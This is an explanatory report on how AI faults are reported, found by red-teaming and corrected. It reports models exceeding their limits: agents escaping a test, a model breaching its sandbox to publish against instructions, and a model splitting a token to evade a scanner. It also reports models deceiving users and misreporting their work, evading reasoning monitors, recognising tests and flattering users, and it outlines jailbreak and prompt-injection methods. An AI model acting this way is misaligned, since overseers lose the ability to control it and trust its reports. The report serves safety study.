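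They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while the staff who receive reports wanted more detail. FLARE-AI is designed to suit both groups. It has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and its questions change according to earlier answers.

| Part of the report | What the researcher gives | Why staff need it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model, its version and how she used it | The same model may behave differently in another product |
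| Type of flaw | Whether it has already caused harm, and whether someone could exploit it deliberately | An incident and a theoretical weakness may need different teams |
| Evidence | A description, steps to repeat the problem and any statistics | Staff can check that the flaw exists |
| Impact | Who is affected, and how badly | Staff can decide what to fix first |
| Publication | Whether the flaw is already public or soon will be | Attackers may learn about it |

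The form has separate questions about the severity for an individual and for society. Some of the academics consulted had pointed out that subtle misinformation might seem trivial in one conversation but become serious across millions. A single severity score could hide that difference.

FLARE-AI also asks at the start whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the form stops and directs the person to specialist authorities, because even possessing or sending the evidence can be illegal. Few of the existing forms gave any guidance on this.

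Once the researcher has finished the report, she can download it and send it herself, or choose recipients from a list. FLARE-AI suggests developers based on the systems she named, and coordinators or databases based on the type of flaw. For the hijacked agents, it might suggest all four companies and CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates fixes for security holes. FLARE-AI keeps no central copy of the report by default, which makes it a less attractive target for anyone seeking unfixed flaws.

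The design is sensible, but there is little evidence yet about its effects. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting flaws they had already found, and their comments led to improvements. Longpre and colleagues have not measured whether the system produces more reports or faster fixes. The system can't make companies read the reports they receive, and it is not designed to satisfy legal reporting duties. It would probably help most with flaws that several companies share, because one careful report could help all of them.

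### Legal protection for researchers

A researcher who tests a system without permission may break the company's terms of use. She could lose her account or face legal action, even if she intends only to report what she finds. A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects people who do such research in good faith.

In an earlier paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and others asked developers to commit to not taking legal action against researchers or suspending their accounts. Protection from suspension matters because a safety classifier can't easily distinguish a researcher from an attacker. A researcher who loses her account after ten tests can't collect the hundreds of answers she needs to prove a bias.

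Some companies already offer partial legal protection in their disclosure policies, but many have no such policy. McGregor and colleagues want governments to protect independent testing even where a company has no formal programme. This would help most with companies that have something to hide, because they have the least reason to offer protection voluntarily.

Protection has to depend on what people do, because a criminal could claim to be a researcher once someone catches him. The conditions could resemble OpenAI's security bounty rules on accounts and other people's data. An intruder who copied a thousand medical letters would not qualify, whatever he said about his intentions. A company's promise of protection can't bind prosecutors or another company whose systems the test affects.

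### Why companies limit outside reports

Companies have some good reasons to restrict what they accept. Skilled staff need a long time to judge reports, and most reports at DEF CON failed the first check. Publishing a flaw can help attackers before the developer has fixed it. Like jailbreaks, some reported problems have no single fault to fix.

Other reasons for keeping incidents private serve the company more than its users. Avin and colleagues noted in 2021 that a developer who discloses an incident may damage its reputation, while competitors who stay silent look safer. Each company might be better off if all of them shared incidents, but none wants to be the first to do so. Avin and colleagues suggested that developers report incidents anonymously to a trusted third party until governments required disclosure.

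Workload is a good reason to require evidence or limit who can win a reward, but a poor reason to have no reporting channel at all. A company can read a report without promising to pay for it, and a short reply explaining why it won't act would at least let the researcher know to try elsewhere.

### When companies must report incidents

Governments have begun to require reports of the most serious incidents, mainly through the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* adds detailed deadlines for companies that sign it.

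| Rule | Who must report | To whom | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The authority in the country where the incident happened | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Depends on the postponed high-risk rules |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harms | August 2025 |
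| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models (the most advanced general models) | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | New York State | 72 hours | January 2027 |

The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the AI Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties on general-purpose models are separate. New York's RAISE Act starts on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

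The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so it could cover a hiring system that unlawfully rejects women. A biased hiring system would almost certainly fall outside SB 53, however many applicants it rejected, because that law concentrates on deaths, injuries, catastrophic risks and loss of control over a model.

Even the broader European duty depends on someone discovering the problem, because the 15 days in Article 73 begin when the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. If nobody compares the results for men and women, the period may never begin. A legal deadline therefore can't do much for the people harmed by a company's systems unless the company has a way to receive outside reports.

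### The Medicare portal

A fault can go undiscovered for more than a month, as happened at OpenAI. On 18 June 2026 one of its AI systems gained access to an online portal for Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older and disabled people. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the government on 10 September.

The government learned of the access after 84 days. OpenAI discovered it between 1 and 31 August, at least 44 days after it began, and took another 10 to 40 days to notify the government, depending on the date of discovery.

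This delay would have been within a 15-day limit from discovery only if OpenAI had discovered the access on or after 26 August. It would have exceeded a 72-hour limit if OpenAI had discovered the access at any time in August. These limits are useful for comparison but may not have applied, because New York's law had not taken effect and California's covers only a narrow set of incidents.

A stricter deadline would have shortened only the second part of the delay. Even if OpenAI had told the government within an hour of the discovery, officials could not have investigated for at least the first six weeks.

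## What does red-teaming before release miss, and what does it catch?

Red-teaming before release is good at catching faults that a skilled attacker would look for. It often misses rare faults, faults nobody thought to test for, and faults that appear only during long or unusual use. Monitoring and bug bounties can find some of these later, but by then the faults may already have hurt someone.

| | Red-teaming before release | Monitoring | Bug bounty |
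|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | From a few dozen attempts to millions | Potentially every conversation | Whatever hunters choose to try |
| Realism | Invented users and simulated tools | Real use | The real product, but staged attacks |
| Skill of the searcher | Often high | Depends on the detectors and reviewers | Varies widely |
| Time available | Until the release date | As long as people use the system | As long as the bounty is open |
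| Main costs | Testers, computing and delay | Detectors, reviewers and lost privacy | Rewards, and staff to check reports |
| Who bears the harm meanwhile | Usually nobody | Users and the people around them | Users and the people around them |

Testing a dangerous ability before release is safe for the public only if the agent can't escape the test. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI and had escaped from a cybersecurity test, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

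### How much can a perfect test result prove?

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on 10,000 conversations, chosen at random from the kind its users will have, and finds no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure may not have come up. If the rate is p, the chance of n tests in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

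(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes all 10,000 tests it is given, the statistical rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate at about 3 in 10,000. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day could therefore pass them all and still fail about 30,000 times a day.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 100 million conversations |
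|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 300 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 100 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

The true number of failures may be much lower than the bound, or zero. But a developer needs about three million tests to rule out a failure rate of one in a million.

Three million tests are affordable if software runs and grades them, since they would cost $30,000 at one cent each. If a person spent two minutes reading each answer, the work would take 100,000 hours, or about a year for 50 people. But software also makes mistakes, and a grader that misses half of all failures would double the upper bound on the failure rate.

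The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Ten thousand rewordings of one question are closer to one test than to 10,000. After each model update, the developer has to repeat the tests for any behaviour the update might have changed.

A released chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day will have three million in about 43 minutes. If it fails in one conversation per million, about three users will encounter the fault in that time. The developer will find out only if a detector flags one of those conversations or a user complains.

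Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cautioned that the absence of observed failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026, change log).

### Searching for faults instead of sampling

Red-teamers can find very rare faults with few tests because they choose what to test. Suppose a chatbot sometimes reads a child's weight in pounds as kilograms and recommends more than twice the right dose of paracetamol. If one conversation in 50,000 includes a question like this, and the chatbot gets one in 20 of them wrong, the fault appears in one conversation in a million. A random sample of 10,000 conversations has a 1% chance of including it. A pharmacist who thought of the problem could ask the question 59 times and have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake.

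Her 59 questions would reveal almost nothing about other faults, such as bad advice on combining two antidepressants. They also wouldn't show how often parents get the wrong dose, because she doesn't know how many of them give the weight in pounds. The developer could estimate that number from its logs after release. Some faults are hard to find even for a tester who is looking for them. For example, a change like GPT-4o's turn to flattery in 2025 may not look like a failure in any single answer.

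Finding many successful attacks can also make red-teaming seem more thorough than it is. Researchers from three universities set two automated attack tools on the same small model. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection and tried attacks that neither copy had seen. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy on 11. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) explains that the tool that found more attacks had probably reworded a few tricks thousands of times. Forty tasks is a small test, but the pattern held in three of the four versions of the experiment.

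Many tests are also too short because they judge the answer to a single message, whereas a real attacker can rephrase a refused request or build up to it gradually. Cisco tested 15 models with both single messages and longer conversations. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that single messages succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 2.7% of cases and longer conversations in 24.7%. For Amazon's Nova Micro, the success rate fell from 64.9% with single messages to 30.9% with longer conversations. A developer therefore can't predict the result of a long test from a short one.

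### Paid contests before release

A red-teaming contest brings in many people with different ideas, which helps find faults that a developer's own staff wouldn't think of. One of the largest ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 on the security company Gray Swan's Arena platform. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, sponsored it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others.

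*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the contest. Participants attacked anonymous AI agents in 44 invented scenarios with simulated tools. In one scenario, participants tried to make a shopping agent buy a gun, although its instructions listed the user's age as 14. In another, they tried to get an agent to reveal a different patient's medical records. The agents ran on 22 models, including several that their developers had not yet released.

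Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attacks on AI agents, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly on every type of forbidden behaviour. Instructions hidden in material that the agent read worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. Many attacks that worked on one model also worked on others, especially those from the same developer.

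The prizes came to $171,800, less than ten cents per attempt and under $3 per success. That excludes staff and computing costs, and many of the successes used the same trick, but it is still very cheap, partly because the participants earn so little. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* describes a security engineer who earned $10,000 from more than 1,000 Arena challenges over almost a year.

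About 3% of the attempts succeeded. Because the participants were trying to make the agents fail, this figure is more useful for judging what a determined attacker could do than for estimating how often ordinary conversations would go wrong. The organisers selected 4,700 of the attacks and tried them on 19 models, two of which had not been in the contest. Most of the agents broke their rules for nearly every behaviour within 10 to 100 attempts. More capable models were not consistently harder to attack.

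Some developers have since improved their defences considerably. In December 2026, Gray Swan published results for a test in which each model faced up to 15 prompt injections. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the attacks compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time, but Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. The attacks differ from those of 2025, so the figures can't be used to measure exactly how much defences have improved.

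Gray Swan relaunched its red-teaming Arena in October 2026 with a contest for hidden-instruction attacks, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that when the Arena opened in 2024, clever participants could usually get past even the best-defended models within about a day, and the most successful was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacks on agents now take much more technical skill, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said that fewer people were both able and willing to attempt them. A contest may therefore find few faults because skilled attackers are scarce, and a bounty may receive no reports for the same reason.

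### Attacks by other AI models

Developers can replace some human testers with software. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models while those models learned to resist. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. The comparison doesn't account for the computing power used to train GPT-Red. OpenAI used as much as for some of its largest training runs of this kind, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026).

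GPT-Red also succeeded outside the laboratory. After practising in a simulation, it attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, cut the price of one item to 50 cents and cancelled another customer's order.

OpenAI trains its models on GPT-Red's attacks, and the models have become much harder to hijack. Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, but about 3.8% of a stronger set of prompt injections still did. If the attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 100 of these injections would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

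### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

Another approach estimates how often a model will fail from tests in which it hasn't failed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, relied on the fact that a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A prompt that gets a refusal today might get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. They called the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability.

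Most of the danger comes from the few prompts most likely to produce harmful output. As the number of prompts grows, the highest probability of harmful output among them tends to rise in a regular way, so researchers can measure it in a small sample and extrapolate to a larger one.

Suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and the most dangerous of 1,000 gets one once in 1,000. Jones and colleagues found a pattern in which the negative natural logarithm of this probability shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Here it falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9, so it would fall to 5.2 at 10,000 prompts and 3.9 at 100,000. The most dangerous of 100,000 prompts should therefore work about 2% of the time, and someone who sent it 50 times would have roughly a two-in-three chance of getting a harmful answer.

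The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability of a harmful answer among 90,000 prompts, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to help decide whether a risk deserves more work, but with an error of that size, a forecast of 300 harmful answers a day could mean 30 or 3,000.

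Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the size of the test. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when one fails. The forecasting method can't predict a failure that depends on a kind of prompt missing from the sample. Jones and colleagues suggested that developers could also use the method after release, to warn that a deployed model was getting close to a failure.

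### Testing with real conversations

OpenAI has tried to make tests more realistic by building them from its users' past conversations. It removes identifying details, cuts each conversation off after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks these replies for known problems, such as lying about tool use, and looks for new ones.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to about 1.3 million conversations and compared it with OpenAI's usual test, which consists of prompts that had caused trouble before. For problems that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, the new method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual test, which is close to chance.

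The method was less useful when little changed. For GPT-5.4, it predicted the rate better than assuming the new model would behave like the last one in only 11 of 20 categories. Its largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of the error to differences between the test software and the real product, which engineers can probably fix.

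Testing before release can miss rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) acknowledges that its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of one million, but it would happen about ten times a day in a service with 100 million daily conversations.

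Past conversations also can't show what people will do with a tool they have never had. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files, so a fault in how the model reads a spreadsheet would probably not appear in their results. The method also depends on an earlier release to supply the conversations it reuses.

Outside researchers rarely have access to such data, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Estimates based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. They were still accurate enough to identify the better of two models more often than chance.

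Agents are harder to test in this way, because a new model might delete a real file or send a real email during the test. OpenAI therefore had another model simulate the responses from the agent's tools. At first, when a third model had to pick the real session from a pair, it wrongly chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, after the researchers gave the simulator more information, such as a copy of the files.

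### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company found several faults in one of its models only after its own staff had begun to use it. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and in May 2026 it announced that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. It then allowed limited use inside the company, under monitoring.

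In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, its internal messaging service. The contest's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. A sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running software, was supposed to block outside posting. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and published its work. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle.

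OpenAI quickly closed the submission but couldn't undo the leak, because other contestants had already seen it. The leak did little harm, though six later record-breaking entries cited the submission.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because the model's code contained an access token, a kind of password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while the program was running, so the scanner never detected the whole token. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

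OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from these incidents. It had found that the model tended to forget its instructions during long tasks, so it trained the model to remember them for longer. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session and can stop it. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour.

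OpenAI judged everything the safeguards missed to be of low severity, but at least one case is debatable. The model issued a command that would have shut down every program it was allowed to stop on the machine, and this caused no harm only because the command timed out before it ran.

The company restored limited access and reported in July that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since. It didn't publish the number of sessions, so outsiders can't apply the rule of three to this result.

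The case is good evidence that OpenAI's earlier tests were too short, but weaker evidence that no test could have found these faults, because the leak to GitHub happened during an internal evaluation. The model managed it because it had an hour to keep trying and a connection it could exploit. Before letting staff use a model, a developer could test it for longer in a better-sealed environment, although the developer would have to guess which real situations to imitate.

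### GPT-6.1 Astra

Two months later, tests before release stopped a different model from reaching the public. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not.

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and didn't always describe its actions accurately. It also went beyond what it had permission to do without checking with the user, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

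The tests worked partly because OpenAI could compare the new model with an earlier one. A model that exceeds its instructions in a few per cent of tests might seem acceptable if nobody knew that the previous version did so less often. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the new model did worse in two safety evaluations. The original Wall Street Journal report didn't name the evaluations, so it isn't clear whether the tests OpenAI had built from the long-running model's failures helped catch these faults.

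The faults were also connected to an improvement. Digital Trends notes that GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early. Persistence helps a user whose program won't run, but it can also lead an agent to work around a deliberate restriction. Jain called balancing the two a difficult trade-off.

OpenAI's customers never encountered these faults, but they had to wait for a better model, and OpenAI lost whatever it would have earned in the meantime. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after shelving its predecessor.

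That model had a related fault. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that, when describing its work, it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles it had met. For example, such a model might report that it has finished checking a company's accounts without mentioning that it couldn't open two of the files. OpenAI knew about the problem before release and said it was investigating the cause. Red-teaming can reveal a fault, but the developer still has to decide whether it is serious enough to delay the product.

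### When models recognise a test

Models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some behavioural tests, according to *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026).

Tests are often easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It usually relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. OpenAI's newer method, which generates replies from past conversations, avoids most of this problem, as GPT-5.2 labelled only 5.1% of those records as tests.

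A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted. In two groups of tests for bad behaviour, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it might be in such a test in 1.2% and 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

A model's written remarks about being tested are an imperfect guide to how often it recognises tests. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found such remarks in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised just as many and mentioned it less often. GPT-6.2 Astra later showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had.

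A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave better. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, the UK AI Security Institute found that it carried out a forbidden attack on simulated software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports the institute's caution that the model's awareness of the simulation could have influenced some of this behaviour. The model might have been more careful if it had believed that real companies would be harmed. The institute still counted the attacks as failures because the model had broken its instructions. Relying on a model to tell a simulation from reality would also be risky, since GPT-5.2 mistook about one in 19 real conversations for a test.

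Real use avoids much of this problem, because the model has real users and few reasons to suspect a test. Developers may still miss deception, because they often detect it by reading a model's written reasoning, and a model may keep its intentions out of that reasoning. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

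Months of ordinary use may also never give a model the opportunity to do something seriously wrong. If a developer wants to know whether its agent would steal a customer's bank password, it makes more sense to leave a fake password where the agent will find it than to wait for the agent to come across a real one and risk the customer's savings. The situation should be realistic enough that the agent doesn't recognise the test.

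## How fast can a fault be corrected after it is found?

A developer that hosts its model can change the model's instructions within hours and restore an earlier version in about a day. Training a filter against a new kind of attack also takes about a day if the developer has prepared for it, but retraining the model can take months. Developers can't correct faults this quickly in copies on other people's computers, or in many of the products that other companies build on their models.

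### Five kinds of correction

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts a developer's options into five kinds. The paper addresses catastrophic risks from hosted models, but most of the options also work for smaller faults. The last column of the table gives illustrative uses.

| Correction | What the developer can do | A problem it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block some accounts, or keep access only for approved ones | A few customers misuse the model |
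| Limits on frequency | Cap the prompts per hour, or the number of users or applications | Agents send scam messages faster than staff can investigate |
| Limits on features | Filter answers, shorten the text the model can handle at once, or stop customers training it further | The model gives dangerous answers on one subject |
| Limits on uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or cut the model off from tools such as web browsers | The model can draft letters safely but can't safely run a power station |
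| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, switch off its computers or destroy it | The harm is severe and no narrower limit stops it |

A developer can combine several responses to a fault. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises the hourly limit on customers' prompts, which makes AI agents much more useful. Journalists then discover that someone is using the agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. It lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the culprits and adding other safeguards.

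The authors divide the response into four stages, which they adapted from computer security:

- **Preparation:** staff decide which signs should trigger a correction, who can order it and what customers will use instead.
- **Monitoring and analysis:** they look for faults and pass serious ones to the people who can act.
- **Execution:** they make the correction and tell customers and regulators.
- **Recovery and follow-up:** they repair the model, restore service and work out how the fault got through.

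Preparation can make correction much faster. If an engineer finds a dangerous fault at 2 a.m. on a Sunday and doesn't know who can switch the model off, the fault remains until somebody reaches an executive. O'Brien and colleagues suggest automatic triggers for faults that do damage quickly, with staff still able to act by hand when the triggers miss something or the decision needs careful thought.

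### Filter, system prompt, retraining or rollback?

When the fault is in a model's answers, engineers usually have four technical options. They can add a filter, such as a classifier, or change the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. They can also retrain the model or roll it back to an earlier version. The times below are rough.

| Correction | Speed | Completeness | Side effects |
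|---|---|---|---|
| Changed system prompt | Hours | Partial, because the model may not follow the new instructions | Can change answers on unrelated subjects |
| Rollback | About a day | Removes faults that came with the update, but not older ones | Loses the update's improvements |
| New filter | A day to a few weeks | Blocks what it recognises, but leaves the model unchanged | Can block harmless requests |
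| Retraining | Weeks to months | Can change the behaviour itself | Can introduce new faults, so it needs fresh tests |

According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), retraining a leading model is so slow and expensive that its safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. A developer can update a separate filter much more often, so it makes sense to start with a quick, partial correction and follow it with a more thorough one.

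### How much harm happens before the correction?

The harm a fault leaves behind depends on how often it occurs, how long it lasts and how much of the damage someone repairs. A rough formula is:

H = p × N × (T_detect + T_fix) × s × (1 − r)

Here p is the chance of failure per use, and N is the number of uses per day. The exposure window is T_detect + T_fix, where T_detect is the number of days until someone finds the fault and T_fix is the number of days from then until the correction works. The average severity of a failure is s, and r is the share of the harm that is repaired.

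Suppose people use a chatbot 100 million times a day, and once in a million uses it gives someone a wrong tax deadline that leads to a £40 fine. Staff take three days to detect the fault and two to fix it. The chatbot makes 100 of these mistakes a day, so over those five days it costs 500 people £20,000 in total. If the company repays 90% of that, their remaining loss is £2,000.

| Change | People affected | Loss after repayment |
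|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | £2,000 |
| Halve the failure rate, p | 250 | £1,000 |
| Halve the daily uses, N | 250 | £1,000 |
| Halve the detection time, from 3 days to 1.5 | 350 | £1,400 |
| Halve the repair time, from 2 days to 1 | 400 | £1,600 |
| Halve the severity, from £40 to £20 | 500 | £1,000 |
| Halve the share repaired, from 90% to 45% | 500 | £11,000 |

Faster detection helps more than a faster fix here, but only because detection took longer. Repayment makes the biggest difference. Repaying 95% instead of 90% would halve the remaining loss, even if the company corrected the fault no sooner.

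When nobody can repair the harm, r is 0. That matters little if each failure is trivial, like a leaked canteen menu. But if each of the 500 mistakes were a fatal error about medicine, about eight people would die even if staff detected the fault within an hour and fixed it within the next. To prevent nearly all of these deaths, the developer would need a much lower failure rate or far fewer users from the start.

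The formula also treats its terms as independent, but they often aren't. Suppose staff notice the tax fault only after 300 failures have produced enough complaints. If the developer releases the chatbot to half as many people, the 300th failure comes after six days instead of three. Another 100 people encounter the fault during the two-day repair, so the total is 400, not the 250 the formula gives. A small first release therefore protects people much less than the table suggests, unless the developer also monitors it more closely.

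A partial correction can help while engineers work on a full one. If a full repair takes two days and 200 people would encounter the fault in that time, a new system prompt that prevents 60% of the failures after the first half day reduces that number to 110. OpenAI similarly used a partial correction followed by a full one in April 2025.

### GPT-4o's flattery

An OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

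The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward signal, a score that makes some answers more likely during training, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A few days earlier, OpenAI had explained the problem more simply in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

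Automated tests before release generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test comparing the new version with the old one, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had discussed that risk for a while, but the release process had no test for it. OpenAI weighed its testers' doubts against the positive results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

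The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of user ratings that OpenAI had added to the training. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them more and then do well in a test that counts such ratings. The expert testers' doubts were better evidence because they didn't depend on user ratings. But such a warning is easy to overrate in hindsight, and OpenAI didn't report how often its testers had doubted an update that turned out to be fine.

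The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI spent the next two days monitoring early use and feedback. Many users were complaining by then, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model had supported delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night, which it said reduced much of the harm. It began a rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

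OpenAI took roughly three days to detect the fault and two more to correct it fully, so users were exposed for about five days. That is fast for a fault that isn't clear from any single answer. But 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and unlike the tax error, this fault affected ordinary conversations. The rollback also couldn't reverse decisions people had already made with the model's encouragement, such as leaving a job. Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions any attempt to find people who had done so.

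Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a release even when the measurements looked good. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to give its testers' impressions more weight. OpenAI hadn't announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It promised to announce even small updates in future and to describe their known limitations.

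### Blocking a jailbreak after one example

A rollback is less useful against jailbreaks, because an older version of the model often has the same weakness. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a developer could instead block a whole family of new jailbreaks after seeing one example. Attackers had publicly broken some of the best defences of the time within hours of release, so the researchers thought adapting quickly might work better than searching for a perfect defence.

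The researchers chose six kinds of attack. One hid a harmful request in a cipher, another built up to it over several messages, and a third filled the prompt with examples of a model giving harmful answers. For each kind, they gave a language model a successful attack and had it try up to 1,000 times to write similar ones. They used the new attacks to update five defences, which they tested on GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models.

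The best defence was a classifier trained further on the new examples. With just one original example of each attack, it reduced the success rate by 99.6% for the same kinds of attack and by 93.6% for altered versions, such as Morse code instead of a simpler cipher. It refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. Adding the generated examples cut the share of all attacks that succeeded from about 12% to about 1.3%. Another defence, which searched for suspicious patterns in the text, worked well on the original attacks but much less well on altered ones.

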